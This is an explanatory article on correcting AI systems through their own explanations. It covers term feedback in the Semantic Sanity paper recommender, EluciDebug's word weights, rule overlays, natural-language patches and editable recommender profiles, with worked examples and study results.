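# Correcting AI systems in the terms they use to explain themselves

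## What does it mean to correct an AI system in its own explanatory terms?

Some AI systems display reasons along with their outputs, such as a few words beside a recommended article, a list of findings beside a diagnosis, or a rule beside a loan decision. Some of these systems let the user correct them in the same terms, by deleting a reason, changing how much it counts, or adding a missing one. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trace this practice to two fields that developed mostly separately. Explainable AI develops ways to make a model's outputs understandable to people, but leaves them as observers. Interactive machine learning develops tools that let people shape a model, usually without seeing its reasons.

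Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer science papers, shows what this kind of answer adds. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, built it to display four terms beside each recommended paper, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each term. Below the paper are the more usual buttons, "More like this" and "Less like this". Suppose the four terms for one paper are "fairness", "agents", "Turing" and "BERT" (the name of a language model), and the reader is tired of agents. Pressing "Less like this" records that the reader dislikes the paper, but not why. The reader might object to any one of the four topics or any combination of them, which makes fifteen possibilities, or to something not listed. A thumbs-down on "agents" tells the system which topic the reader dislikes. A participant in the site's user study liked the term buttons for this reason, since many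 papers "cover some topics I like but also some that I don't".

Rating the whole paper is label feedback, which conveys only that an output is right, wrong or liked. Rating a term is explanation-based feedback, which adds, removes, reweights or corrects a term in the system's explanation. Given enough examples, labels can convey a reason too. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined engineer, Alice, who files a colleague's message about hockey under "sports" and has to hope that the mail program learns from the topic and not the sender. More messages from the same colleague on other subjects would let the program distinguish the two, but the hockey season may be over before Alice has collected them.

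### What the model computes and what the user sees

A model feature is a quantity the model uses in its calculations. Semantic Sanity's model turns each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers and ranks papers by a weighted sum of those numbers. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a reader. A concept, by contrast, is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "about fairness" or "bone spur".

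The explanatory vocabulary is the set of terms in which a system states its reasons and accepts corrections. Semantic Sanity draws its terms from the 20,000 most common words and two-word phrases in its papers. Each term also needs a grounding, a link to the inputs or internal states that the system counts as instances of it. This link is weak in Semantic Sanity. A paper counts as an instance of "fairness" to the extent that it uses the word more than other papers do, so a paper about fairness that never uses the word does not count.

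Words can identify what a model responded to more precisely than the highlighted pixels that many image systems offer as explanations. Teso and colleagues give the example of a highlighted red sports car. The highlight does not show whether the model responded to a car, to a sports car or to the colour red, so a user cannot tell which of these to object to.

Explanations reach the screen by two routes. Semantic Sanity takes the post-hoc route, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first and supplies the account. The second model computes

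score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x measures how prominent a term is in the paper and each w is the weight of that term. The site chooses the four displayed terms from those with large products of w and x. The other route is a built-in explanation, which comes from the very calculation that produces the output. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, describe a family of such models, which includes the concept bottleneck models of a later section. They first compute how strongly each concept is present in the input, c₁ to cₖ, and then score each possible answer as

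score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

The explanation is the list of weights and concept values. The two formulas look nearly the same, but editing them has different effects. Setting a weight to zero in the built-in formula changes the answer. Semantic Sanity's second model only imitates the recommender, so the same edit there changes the imitation but not how the recommender ranks papers.

A faithful explanation identifies what actually drove the model's output. Built-in explanations are faithful in a limited sense, because once the weights and concept values are fixed, nothing else about the input can affect the score. The concept names can still be misleading, since the step from raw input to concept remains opaque, as Bontempelli and colleagues stress. A value labeled "wheel" may respond to something that tends to accompany wheels. Post-hoc explanations lack even the limited guarantee, so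 a user may try to correct a fault that is in the explanation and not in the model. Teso and colleagues regard that effort as wasted. They also accept that some unfaithfulness is inevitable, because a full account would overwhelm the user and could take too long to compute.

An explanation of a model can omit information or distort it. Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation complete when it leaves out nothing important and sound when everything in it is true of the model. An explanation that shows ten of a model's 10,000 features is sound but incomplete. One that presents a neural network as a decision tree is unsound because it describes a different model.

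### Four things a correction can mean

A user who disagrees with an explanation may want a term to count for more or less. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what people could explain to AI systems, gives the example of a doctor who assigns an importance of 0.8 to a raised white blood cell count, 0.4 to fever and 0.2 to the patient's history. If a system ranks fever highest among the same three findings, the doctor accepts its terms but disagrees with their weights.

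Sometimes a term should not count at all. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a system explains a loan decision with a rule, and the user deletes the clause "Gender = male". Merely lowering the clause's weight would still treat gender as relevant to the decision. By deleting it, the user rules gender out, so a model that then inferred gender from another column would still be violating the correction.

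A system can also misread a case when the term and its weight are both fine. Lee and colleagues point out that "BERT" often refers to a gene in biology papers. A reader who follows language models might therefore receive a genetics paper with "BERT" among the reasons, because the system gave the term the wrong value for that one paper. A thumbs-down on "BERT", though the obvious response, would be a mistake because it would push away the papers the reader wants.

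Finally, the system's vocabulary may lack the term a correction needs. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) gave nine students transcripts from a study of how people debug spreadsheets, with each segment labeled with a code such as "Seeking Information". The students believed a computer had assigned the codes, but a researcher had assigned them and the team had then changed 30% at random. Asked to fix the errors and explain the fixes, one student pointed to the phrase "Why does" as a sign that the speaker wanted information. A classifier that works on single words has one weight for "why" and another for "does" but none for the phrase, and adjusting those two weights does not create one.

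In the built-in formula, the doctor changes a weight, the loan officer sets one to zero, the reader of the genetics paper disputes a concept value, and the student adds a concept. Bontempelli and colleagues propose checking the concepts before changing the weights. If some subset of the available concepts is sound and sufficient to reach the right answer, the user should repair the weights; otherwise the concepts need repair first. This order makes sense because a weight means little if its concept is faulty. In models that learn their own concepts, the instruction "do not use concept 7" stops working as intended once further training changes what concept 7 represents.

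Semantic Sanity's buttons do not distinguish these cases. A thumbs-down can mean either "less" or "not at all", and there is no button for reporting a misread or missing term.

### Three places where a concept can be missing

When the term a user wants is missing, the cause may be the model, the explanation or the user, and each needs a different fix.

The model may not represent something that matters. Dix and colleagues give the example of a doctor who might mention an "irregular heart rhythm" or a patient's "gray pallor". The irregular rhythm is present in the heart trace that the system also receives, so a model could in principle learn it from labelled traces. The doctor can see the pallor at the bedside, but it does not appear in the trace, so advice cannot help the model detect it unless someone records it as a new input. The model's design can also limit what it represents. Students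 in the 2010 transcript study appealed 44 times to relationships between words or segments, such as one segment continuing another, but naive Bayes, a common text classification method, does not represent such relationships.

In other cases the model represents the property, but the explanation has no term for it. Semantic Sanity's paper representations come from a network that learned to place papers near the papers they cite. These representations may well encode that a paper belongs to a certain school of work, even if no common word or two-word phrase marks that school. Ten of the 21 participants in the user study complained about the quality of the terms, and five of them found the terms too general. Fixing this requires a better list of terms but no change to how the recommender represents papers.

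Sometimes the person has no word for what the model uses. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it rested on a general pattern people have yet to identify. People can learn such concepts. The paper cites 2023 work in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title. But a user cannot strike out or endorse a reason until someone has identified and named it.

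Hewitt and colleagues describe the problem as two overlapping sets, the concepts people have and the concepts machines have. This description cannot represent the deficient term list, which is a property of the interface and can exist even where person and model share the concept. They also doubt that the overlap is as clean as it looks. A shared word can hide a difference in grounding. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of text. "Sentiment" was a reasonable name for it, but Hewitt and colleagues think the unit's behaviour probably departs from the human notion in systematic ways.

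The first two gaps look identical to the user. In both cases the word is missing from the screen, and nothing there indicates whether the model lacks the concept or only the list does.

### From advice to exchange

The hope of improving a program by telling it things is nearly as old as AI research. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", by someone with little or no knowledge of how it worked. In his example of a trip to the airport, the program stores sentences in a formal language, such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)), and rules about when one can walk or drive. From these it deduces that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport. If the car were somewhere else, changing one sentence would change the plan.

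McCarthy contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved the weights it gave to various factors in a position. McCarthy argued that no scheme of the time could discover a new abstraction, such as the principle of the opposition in checkers. This is an early example of the difference between reweighting a term and supplying a missing one. The advice taker was still only a plan, but it would reason with sentences, so its features and its vocabulary would be the same thing. A neural recommender lacks this advantage because it works on unnamed numbers, with no obvious place to put the sentence "less about agents".

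In McCarthy's design, a person gave advice to the machine. Donald Michie later emphasised communication in the opposite direction, and called machine learning "strong" only if it also conveys what it has learned in a form people can understand. The 2010 work on explanatory debugging combined the two directions, with the program showing its reasons for a decision and the user marking the mistakes in them. By 2015 Kulesza and colleagues had made it a principle that users should make their corrections directly in the explanation on the screen.

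*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) sets out a protocol for the exchange, in which each party gives a prediction and an explanation and compares both with the other's. A party replies "ratify" if both match and "reject" if neither does. If only one matches, it replies "revise" when it changes its own account and "refute" when it does not. A right answer with a wrong explanation is therefore not ratified, though a check of the prediction alone would count it as a success. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried the protocol with a language model and two chemists on plans for making drug molecules. In 8 of 20 sessions with one chemist and 11 of 20 with the other, the model used only "ratify" and "revise", and revised at least once. Neither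 chemist did the same in any session. The tags show who gave way, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that yields to any contradiction would produce the same tags.

### The forms that explanations and answers take

Current AI systems offer several kinds of explanation, and the kind largely determines what a user can correct. Teso and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which a loan application can illustrate.

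| Explanation | What the user sees | A possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | The relative importance of job, salary and age | Mark age as irrelevant |
| Example attribution | A similar application that the lender approved earlier | Relabel the earlier case |
| Rule | "Approve if salary > 50k and age > 24" | Change or delete a clause |
| Concept attribution | "Professional" counted in favour | Change its weight, or dispute that it applies |

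Some researchers use explanations to train a model from scratch, others to edit a working model, and others to find and fix a model's faults. Kulesza and colleagues called for faithful explanations, changes that users can undo, and systems that always honour feedback, among other requirements. Teso and colleagues later found no general method that met them all.

Dix and colleagues start from what people give AI systems. Most often this is examples, labels, ratings, and traces of behaviour such as clicks and purchases; they treat a thumbs-up as a delayed label. Less commonly, people accept, reject or edit a system's rules or explanations. An expert who accepts an output but rejects the reason for it is already giving information that a label can't express. Dix and colleagues are most interested in explanations that users compose themselves. These can be constraints on features, ranging from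 "age must be used" through "age is large" to "age >= 18", importance scores like the doctor's, or intermediate features like the irregular heart rhythm. Free text lets users express the most, but it is the hardest to use because even identifying the new terms in it is difficult.

These proposals were not tested with users, but one of them now exists as software. Query-by-Browsing is a database tool in which the user ticks wanted and unwanted rows and the system infers a query that separates them. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a new version that also accepts the user's reasons, either for the whole selection or for a single row. Reasons for single rows are harder to handle. A recruiter may choose one candidate for a doctorate and a high publication rate, and another for industrial experience and large grants. It is easy to restrict a learning algorithm to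 the columns a user names for the whole table, but making it rely on publications for one row and grants for the next may require changes to the algorithm itself.

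## How does "more of this, less of that" reach the model?

When a model calculates with the same terms it displays, each term has a number that the user can change to get more or less of that topic. Semantic Sanity's recommender has no number for "agents", so a reader's thumbs-down on that term has to change the recommendations indirectly.

### A classifier that computes with the words it shows

EluciDebug, a prototype that Kulesza and colleagues built in 2015, looks like an email program. It sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball, and lets the user change how much each word counts. The sorting is done by multinomial naive Bayes, a version of the text classification method that works from word counts. For each folder it computes

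score = folder's share of the known messages × P(word₁ | folder) × P(word₂ | folder) × …

and the folder with the higher score gets the message. A word that occurs twice enters the product twice. The probability of a word in a folder comes from counting:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing count p is a number of imaginary occurrences added to F. Programmers usually set it to 1. Without it, a word that never occurred in the folder's training messages would get a probability of zero, which would make the whole product zero regardless of the other words.

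EluciDebug lets the user set p, the number added to a word's count in a folder. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each with p = 1, and each folder's training messages contain 90 occurrences of those words. "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 90) = 0.04 for hockey and (1 + 1)/(10 + 90) = 0.02 for baseball, a ratio of 2. A hockey fan knows that the word is a much better clue, and drags its hockey bar up until p is 11. The hockey probability becomes (11 + 3)/(20 + 90) = 0.127, and the ratio rises to 6.4. If the folders are the same size and a message contains "Stanley" once and no other word from the list, its chance of going to hockey rises from 67% to 86%.

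As a small side effect, the edit lowers the hockey probability of every other word by about 9%, because the denominator for hockey has grown from 100 to 110. A word that was equally common in both folders is now slight evidence for baseball, and a user who boosts many hockey words weakens each boost.

More training data would also weaken the boost. If the fan keeps labelling messages until all the counts are ten times as large, "Stanley" has 30 occurrences out of 900 in hockey and 10 out of 900 in baseball. With p still at 11, the ratio is 3.7, compared with 2.8 without any advice. The advice at first more than tripled the ratio, but now it adds less than a third. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling p whenever the counts change, so that p stays in proportion to F and the sum of p stays in proportion to the sum of F. In the example, p grows to 110 and the sum of p to 200, and (110 + 30)/(200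 + 900) is 0.127 again. But a mistaken tip doesn't fade either, so the user has to notice it and take it back.

Rescaling follows the principle that a system should always honour feedback. Two other principles are in tension, because explanations should be complete but should not overwhelm the user, and a complete list of words easily can. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, because tests had shown that fifty did no better. One chart shows all the words in use, and the user can add, remove or reweight them there. An undo button lets the user reverse any number of changes. Users should see the effect of even a small correction, so arrows mark every number that has just gone up or down, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders.

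### Editing words compared with labelling messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages and another 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full version of EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

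People with the full version labelled 47 messages on average, added about 35 words, removed 8 and adjusted weights 18 times. They threw out most of the ten words the system had started with. People with the plain version labelled 182 messages. The full-version group finished with better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The full-version group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Most of that difference came from words that the classifier relied on even though they had no obvious link to a topic. Few people in either group realised that folder size mattered too, though the full version showed a chart of it.

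The ranking reversed when the researchers retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the labelled messages. The people who had only labelled now averaged 0.94, and the word editors 0.87. The editors' earlier lead had depended on the plain version being limited to ten words, while the editors built lists of about 36. An ordinary text classifier has no such limit. But the people who only labelled had also supplied nearly four times as many labels, and they were never ahead after an equal number of actions. An edit to a word helped more than a label, but labelling was so quick that half an hour of it produced the best classifiers of all. Alice can't do the same, because it takes hundreds of messages and she has only a few hockey emails from one colleague.

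*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) examines how much more time an expert can spend on a term than on a label before labelling becomes the better use of that time. The system proposes rules for an expert to accept or reject. One rule marks a restaurant review as negative if a language model would complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is…" with "terrible". An accepted rule labels every text it covers. Across six datasets, a mix of rules and labels worked better than labels alone, even when judging a rule took up to nine times as long as labelling a text. With as few as ten questions to the expert, the system got better results than label-only methods did with 100. The expert's job is easier than that of EluciDebug's users, who had to think of the words themselves.

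### Turning a term into examples

In that system, an accepted rule produces labelled texts, and the classifier learns from those texts, not from the rule itself. LIMEADE, a method Lee and colleagues developed and used in Semantic Sanity, applies the same idea to a single term in an explanation.

Changing the term's weight in the simple model that imitates the recommender would not determine how to change the recommender itself, because many different recommenders would have the same simple imitation. For example, two changes to the recommender might both move papers about agents down, but one might leave the rest of the list alone while the other reorders it.

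LIMEADE avoids the problem by using examples, which any trainable model can accept. It works in five steps:

1. A simple model imitates the opaque one for the item in question, and the system displays the terms that matter most.
2. The user marks one term as positive or negative.
3. The system gathers examples that contain the term. They may be real items from an unlabelled pool or artificial ones, such as a document made up of nothing but the chosen word.
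4. Each example gets the user's mark as its label, and a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original item.
5. The system adds these pseudo-examples to the training data and retrains the model.

The weights in the fourth step make a reader's advice apply mainly to similar items. If a reader endorses "BERT" beside a paper on language models, other language-model papers that mention BERT should count for more than papers on the BERT gene. The weights are also needed because the imitation may be accurate only for similar items.

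As a shortcut, Semantic Sanity finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent, averages the lists of numbers that represent them, and adds the average to the reader's history as if it were a single paper the reader had liked or disliked. It uses the same 100 papers whichever recommendation the reader was looking at, so the feedback keeps little of the local weighting. The average also reflects whatever else the papers have in common, so if many papers on agents also concern games, a thumbs-down on "agents" will probably push down papers on games too. Four of the 21 people in the user study commented on the strength of the term buttons, and all four found them too strong. The team later weakened the buttons' effect.

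Generating new examples can help define a concept's boundaries more carefully. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023), a small local model learns one user's concept, and the language model GPT-3 writes new texts, prioritizing those on which the local model and the main model disagree. The user labels these texts, and each label improves either the local model or the main one. The method did better than plain data collection even when the user's first examples were biased. The user still has to label texts, though they are better chosen.

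*ELIXIR* (2021) takes feedback without words. It explains a recommendation by pairing it with an item from the user's history, and the user likes or dislikes the pair. A dislike suggests that the user doesn't want whatever the two items have in common. The user doesn't have to name the shared property, so the system has to infer which one they meant.

All these methods are ways of telling a model to favour or avoid a feature. Telling it to ignore a feature takes different examples, in which the feature varies but the label stays the same.

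### Does a term help more than another example?

Lee and colleagues report that people's advice can correct an opaque model even when the model's features differ from the terms of the advice. Their results are mixed on whether giving advice improves the model more easily than labelling more examples.

The most favourable evidence for LIMEADE comes from images. The experiment used twenty classifiers, each for one kind of object, such as giraffes or fire hydrants, and each trained on one picture with the object and one without. Their average accuracy was 67%. Each classifier then received one more picture with the object and one more without. In the baseline, these pictures joined the training set. In the LIMEADE version, a simulated user marked the patches containing the object as positive and the most influential patch in the other picture as negative. The system then retrieved similar patches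 and pictures from an unlabelled pool and trained on those. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.33 points with LIMEADE and 8.21 with the baseline, and LIMEADE was ahead for 16 of the 20 objects. The gains varied considerably between objects. For motorcycles, LIMEADE added 16.0 points and the baseline 9.4, while for scissors LIMEADE added 4.9 and the baseline 6.5. When the classifiers started from ten examples instead of two, LIMEADE brought no significant improvement over the baseline.

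The design somewhat favours LIMEADE. Its update drew extra pictures from the pool and the baseline's did not, so some of the difference may be due to the pictures rather than the advice. The researchers also used 800 labelled pictures of each object to choose how many neighbours to retrieve and how heavily to weight them, which someone with four labelled pictures could not do. Lee and colleagues suggest that the null result with ten examples may have occurred because the models had already learned where the objects were. They think it more likely that the background was useful to the models, so advice to attend to the object would steer them away from helpful evidence.

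The 21 participants in the user study each built a feed on a topic of their choice, once with the term buttons and once in a version without explanations, with up to ten minutes for each. All 21 felt more in control with the buttons, and 17 trusted that version more. They then rated the top 20 papers from each feed without knowing which feed a paper came from. The feeds did not differ significantly in quality, though the one built without buttons scored slightly higher. The participants' greater sense of control is therefore not evidence that their advice improved the recommendations.

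It is also unclear how much of that feeling came from giving advice, since the plain version had no explanations. People who had more trust in the version with buttons had rated about five more terms on average than those who preferred the plain one. This suggests that responding to the explanations mattered, though people who like a system may also use it more. Correcting a system doesn't always improve people's opinion of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports more negative judgements among people who corrected an object detector's errors.

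A second test used logs from people who had come to the site on their own. The team took 30 feeds with 1,636 rated papers, where users had also rated an average of 4.4 terms, and trained rankers with and without the term ratings. The scores are NDCG, which measures how near the top of a list the wanted items appear. A perfect order scores 1.

| Rated papers used in training | Papers only | Papers and terms | Gain from terms |
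|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.899 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.005 |

The terms helped significantly over all three sizes together, and they helped most when there were few rated papers. With the terms, the ranker did about as well on two papers as it did on five without them, and about as well on five as on ten. But the terms were extra feedback, and between four and five rated terms helped about as much as three to five more rated papers, or roughly one paper per term. Lee and colleagues likewise found no significant advantage over a comparable number of labelled examples.

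This is a weaker result than EluciDebug's, where one edit to a word did about as much as two labels. Of the many differences between the two studies, the most notable is that dragging a bar in EluciDebug changes only the number the user had in mind, while a pseudo-example carries the user's term together with everything else the 100 papers share.

### The most faithful terms soon repeat

Semantic Sanity's early users ran into another problem. Suppose a user gives "fairness" a thumbs-up. Papers about fairness rise in the feed, and "fairness" becomes the strongest reason for recommending each of them. If the system always displays its strongest reasons, the same few terms soon appear beside every paper, and the user has nothing new to approve or reject. Lee and colleagues call this the explanation-action tradeoff, because the terms that best explain the recommendations are not the ones that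 give the user the most to act on.

To remedy this, the site chooses terms partly at random. A term's chance of appearing is proportional to its contribution raised to a power γ, set at 4. If three terms contribute 3, 2 and 1, their chances for a given slot are in the ratio 81 to 16 to 1, so the strongest is chosen about 83% of the time. With γ = 1 it would be chosen half the time, and as γ increases, its chance approaches 100%. The site also avoids filling two of a paper's four slots with words that share a stem, such as "fair" and "fairness".

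The team counted the different terms shown beside the top eight papers in 300 users' feeds. The count was lower when the system always showed the strongest terms than when it sampled terms randomly, and lower still for users who had given more advice. With random sampling, the count stayed fairly steady regardless of how much advice users had given. The user study used the sampling version, but one participant still complained that within minutes there was little new to rate.

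The tradeoff resembles the choice in recommendation between showing a safe favourite and trying something new. One difference is that an unusual paper may turn out to be worth recommending again, while there is no reason to repeat a less faithful explanation once it has drawn a useful answer. EluciDebug avoids the tradeoff by always showing its complete list of words, which is practical with 36 words but not with Semantic Sanity's 20,000.

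The choice of terms may also matter because the explanations people see influence the feedback they give. *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people gave feedback on an image classifier. Those who saw its explanations gave reasons closer to the AI's own. Repetitive explanations might therefore limit what users think to correct, as well as what they have buttons for.

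### Rules laid over an unchanged model

A correction can also take effect without any change to the model. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer of user rules called an interactive overlay. In its example, a lender has been approving applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and hold a master's degree. A new policy lowers the age limit to 26, but the model has learned from the old decisions. The user sees the old rule as an explanation and changes the age in it from 30 to 26.

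A 28-year-old then applies, and the model rejects the application. The applicant meets the revised rule but not the old one, so the overlay copies the application, changes the age to 31, and runs the model on the copy. If the model approves the copy, age was the obstacle, and the applicant gets the loan. If it rejects the copy too, something else counts against the applicant, and the rejection stands. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint applies the user's rule regardless of the model's output for the copy, and is meant for cases such as legal requirements.

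The soft version is better than a simple filter because it runs the model a second time. A filter that approved everyone who met the new rule would ignore the other factors the model uses. The overlay also takes effect immediately, which is useful for a spam filter or a policy with a fixed starting date.

The overlay approach is limited by its dependence on the underlying model. Daly and colleagues tested it with a simulated user on four standard datasets. In most cases the soft overlay improved accuracy between retrainings. When the model had learned from only 2% of the data, the soft overlay soon fell behind a competitor that retrained on new labels, because the altered copies still went to a poor model. The hard overlay beat the competitor, but by then most of its predictions came from the rules rather than the model. The simulated user's rules were also drawn from the whole dataset, including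 the test cases, so these results show what an exceptionally well-informed user could achieve.

Several of the same researchers later put user rules into the model itself. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) turns each rule into pseudo-examples. It takes a case that satisfies the rule, finds similar cases that also satisfy it, and creates a new case in between. For example, it might combine a 24-year-old who earns 60,000 and a 28-year-old who earns 80,000 into a 26-year-old who earns 70,000. The new case gets the outcome that the rule prescribes. The system retrains the model after each batch of new cases and keeps the batch only if it improves a score that combines the model's agreement with the rules and its accuracy on cases the rules don't cover.

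On a breast cancer dataset, this score rose by 0.03 to 0.04 with FROTE, barely changed with the soft overlay, and fell by more than 0.2 with the hard one. Alkan and colleagues conclude that the rules were too far from what the model had learned for the overlay to work well. The rules were strange because the researchers had made them by randomly altering existing ones, for example by changing "greater than" to "less than". Part of the gap may also arise because the hard overlay and FROTE's score treat edits differently. If a user raises an age limit from 26 to 30, the hard overlay rejects a 28-year-old because the old rule no longer holds. FROTE's score treats the new rule as irrelevant to that applicant and counts the old outcome as correct, though most lenders would presumably want the rejection.

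Even so, overlays cause problems over time. Teso and colleagues call this one a "band-aid" that gives worse results as the intended behaviour moves away from the model's. Alkan and colleagues add that patches become hard to maintain as they accumulate. Daly and colleagues propose a sensible compromise of tracking how often the soft and hard answers differ and retraining when they differ more often.

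Rules about age and income need columns to refer to. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, extend the idea to free text. A developer writes a patch such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of the model estimates the probability g that the condition applies to a given review. Another produces a prediction that takes the hint into account. The final answer is

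g × (prediction with the hint) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive, and the hint raises this to 95%. If g is 0.9, the result is about 88%. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", g might be 0.05, and the prediction hardly changes. The effect of a patch therefore depends on what its condition means, not just on whether a word appears.

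Murty and colleagues found that it could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match the effect of one to seven patches. In reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, patches raised the share of predictions that followed the developer's rule from 54% to 80%. Where the patches did not apply, they left 99% of predictions unchanged. A patch thus achieved much more than a term did in Semantic Sanity, but the patches came from developers who had read 10 to 20 of the model's errors and knew what was wrong. The model also needed a special round of training before it could use patches.

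*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) applies such rules to the output of large language models. In one example, if a response contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the system should suppress the endorsement and add a source. Users define each concept in a sentence or two, and a language model decides which responses contain it. Twelve safety experts at Apple used the tool to write policies for a feature that summarises messages. The language model matched responses to concepts correctly 86% of the time, and when it gets a match wrong, even a well-written rule can misfire.

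### Successors to LIMEADE

Few later systems were designed to carry corrections from a simple imitation back to an opaque model. *DeforestVis* (2023) presents a tool that lets experts adjust the thresholds of an imitation but doesn't carry their changes back to the original model, a step the paper calls "generally unaddressed". *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (October 2026), a survey, still lists learning from users' revisions of explanations as future work.

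The closest recent successor, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), presents CoExplain, which explains a neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. When a user edits the tree, CoExplain builds a network that computes exactly what the new tree specifies, rather than searching for a matching change to the old network. Further training can then fine-tune the thresholds or, if the user wants, rearrange the branches, within limits that keep the result close to the user's version.

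The help with thresholds addresses a need found in a preliminary study, in which fourteen students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They had firm ideas about which factors mattered but were unsure where to put the cut-offs. Most also preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic", one said. In the main study, with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model matched their views more closely. Editing with CoExplain's assistance took fewer edits and less time than editing by hand. CoExplain relies on data with named columns such as income or floor area, which a recommender like Semantic Sanity's lacks.

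*WeightRec* (2026) edits a recommender's parameters directly, which LIMEADE avoided. A language model traces the recommender's errors to particular parameters and writes a short program that changes them. The method uses records of what users did, not reasons they gave, so it cannot yet take advice. It does show two problems with direct editing: changing one parameter can alter recommendations elsewhere, and an edit looks better than it is if it is tested on the data that suggested it.

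Term buttons have not become standard in recommenders of scientific papers. *Scholar Inbox* (2025) has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for whole papers. *Omakase* (2026) began with an ordinary shared document in which researchers describe their interests, and a language model reads it before choosing papers. A reader who wants fewer papers about agents edits the document.

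## How do people edit what recommender services say about them?

The document that Omakase reads is a user profile, a description of a person that a recommender uses to choose what to show. Most recommenders learn this description from clicks, ratings and viewing time, and store it as a list of numbers that the person cannot read or correct. To make it editable, designers need to connect those numbers to words. They have scored items on tags, looked for directions in the numbers that match a word, and written the profile in words from the start. Since December 2025, Instagram has let users edit a list of topics that it infers from their activity.

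### Like this, but less violent

In critiquing, a user reacts to an item by describing how a better one would differ. Someone who enjoyed a crime film might ask for one like it but less violent. Ordinary tags are little help here, because a "violent" tag doesn't show how violent a film is, and many violent films never get one. In *The Tag Genome*, Vig, Sen and Riedl (2012) gave each film a score between 0 and 1 for every tag. A model estimates the scores from users' tags, ratings and reviews, so a film can score 0.8 on "violent" even if nobody has tagged it.

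The system answers the request by looking for films that score lower on "violent" and about the same on everything else. These aims conflict, because the least violent film in the catalogue may be a nature documentary, while the closest match to the crime film may be nearly as violent. The system therefore needs a rule for how much similarity to give up for a given drop in violence.

Vig applied the idea in Movie Tuner, a tool on a free film site. Users look up a film, see tags that describe it and ask for more or less of each, which changes the list of similar films. According to the Star Tribune, one of the tags for *The Social Network*, a drama about the founding of Facebook, was "serial killer", though a few clicks could minimise its effect. As with "BERT" on a genetics paper, the clicks record a preference but don't correct the film's wrong score.

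In *Tag Expression*, by Vig, Soukup and colleagues, users marked whether a tag was a reason they liked a film, a reason they disliked it, or neither, and 553 people supplied 27,773 marks. The neutral option lets users accept that a film is violent without asking for more or less violence, which they cannot do with Semantic Sanity's thumbs up and thumbs down.

### "Funny" as a direction

A single score per film works badly for terms that people use differently, such as "funny". For these terms, *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) presents a method that starts from collaborative filtering, which learns from people's ratings or choices and needs no descriptions of the items. Collaborative filtering gives each user and each item a list of numbers, called a vector. It adjusts the vectors so that multiplying each of a user's numbers by the matching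 number for an item, then adding up the products, predicts how much the user likes the item. Films that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors.

None of these numbers has a name, but a word may correspond to a direction in the space they define. To find the direction for "funny", the system compares films that people have tagged as funny with films that they haven't, and picks the direction that best separates the two groups. Researchers call this direction a concept activation vector. The system scores a film's funniness by how far the film lies along it. Because the item vectors reflect people's choices, the method also helps identify which tags matter for recommendation. A tag with no clear direction probably has little to do with what people choose.

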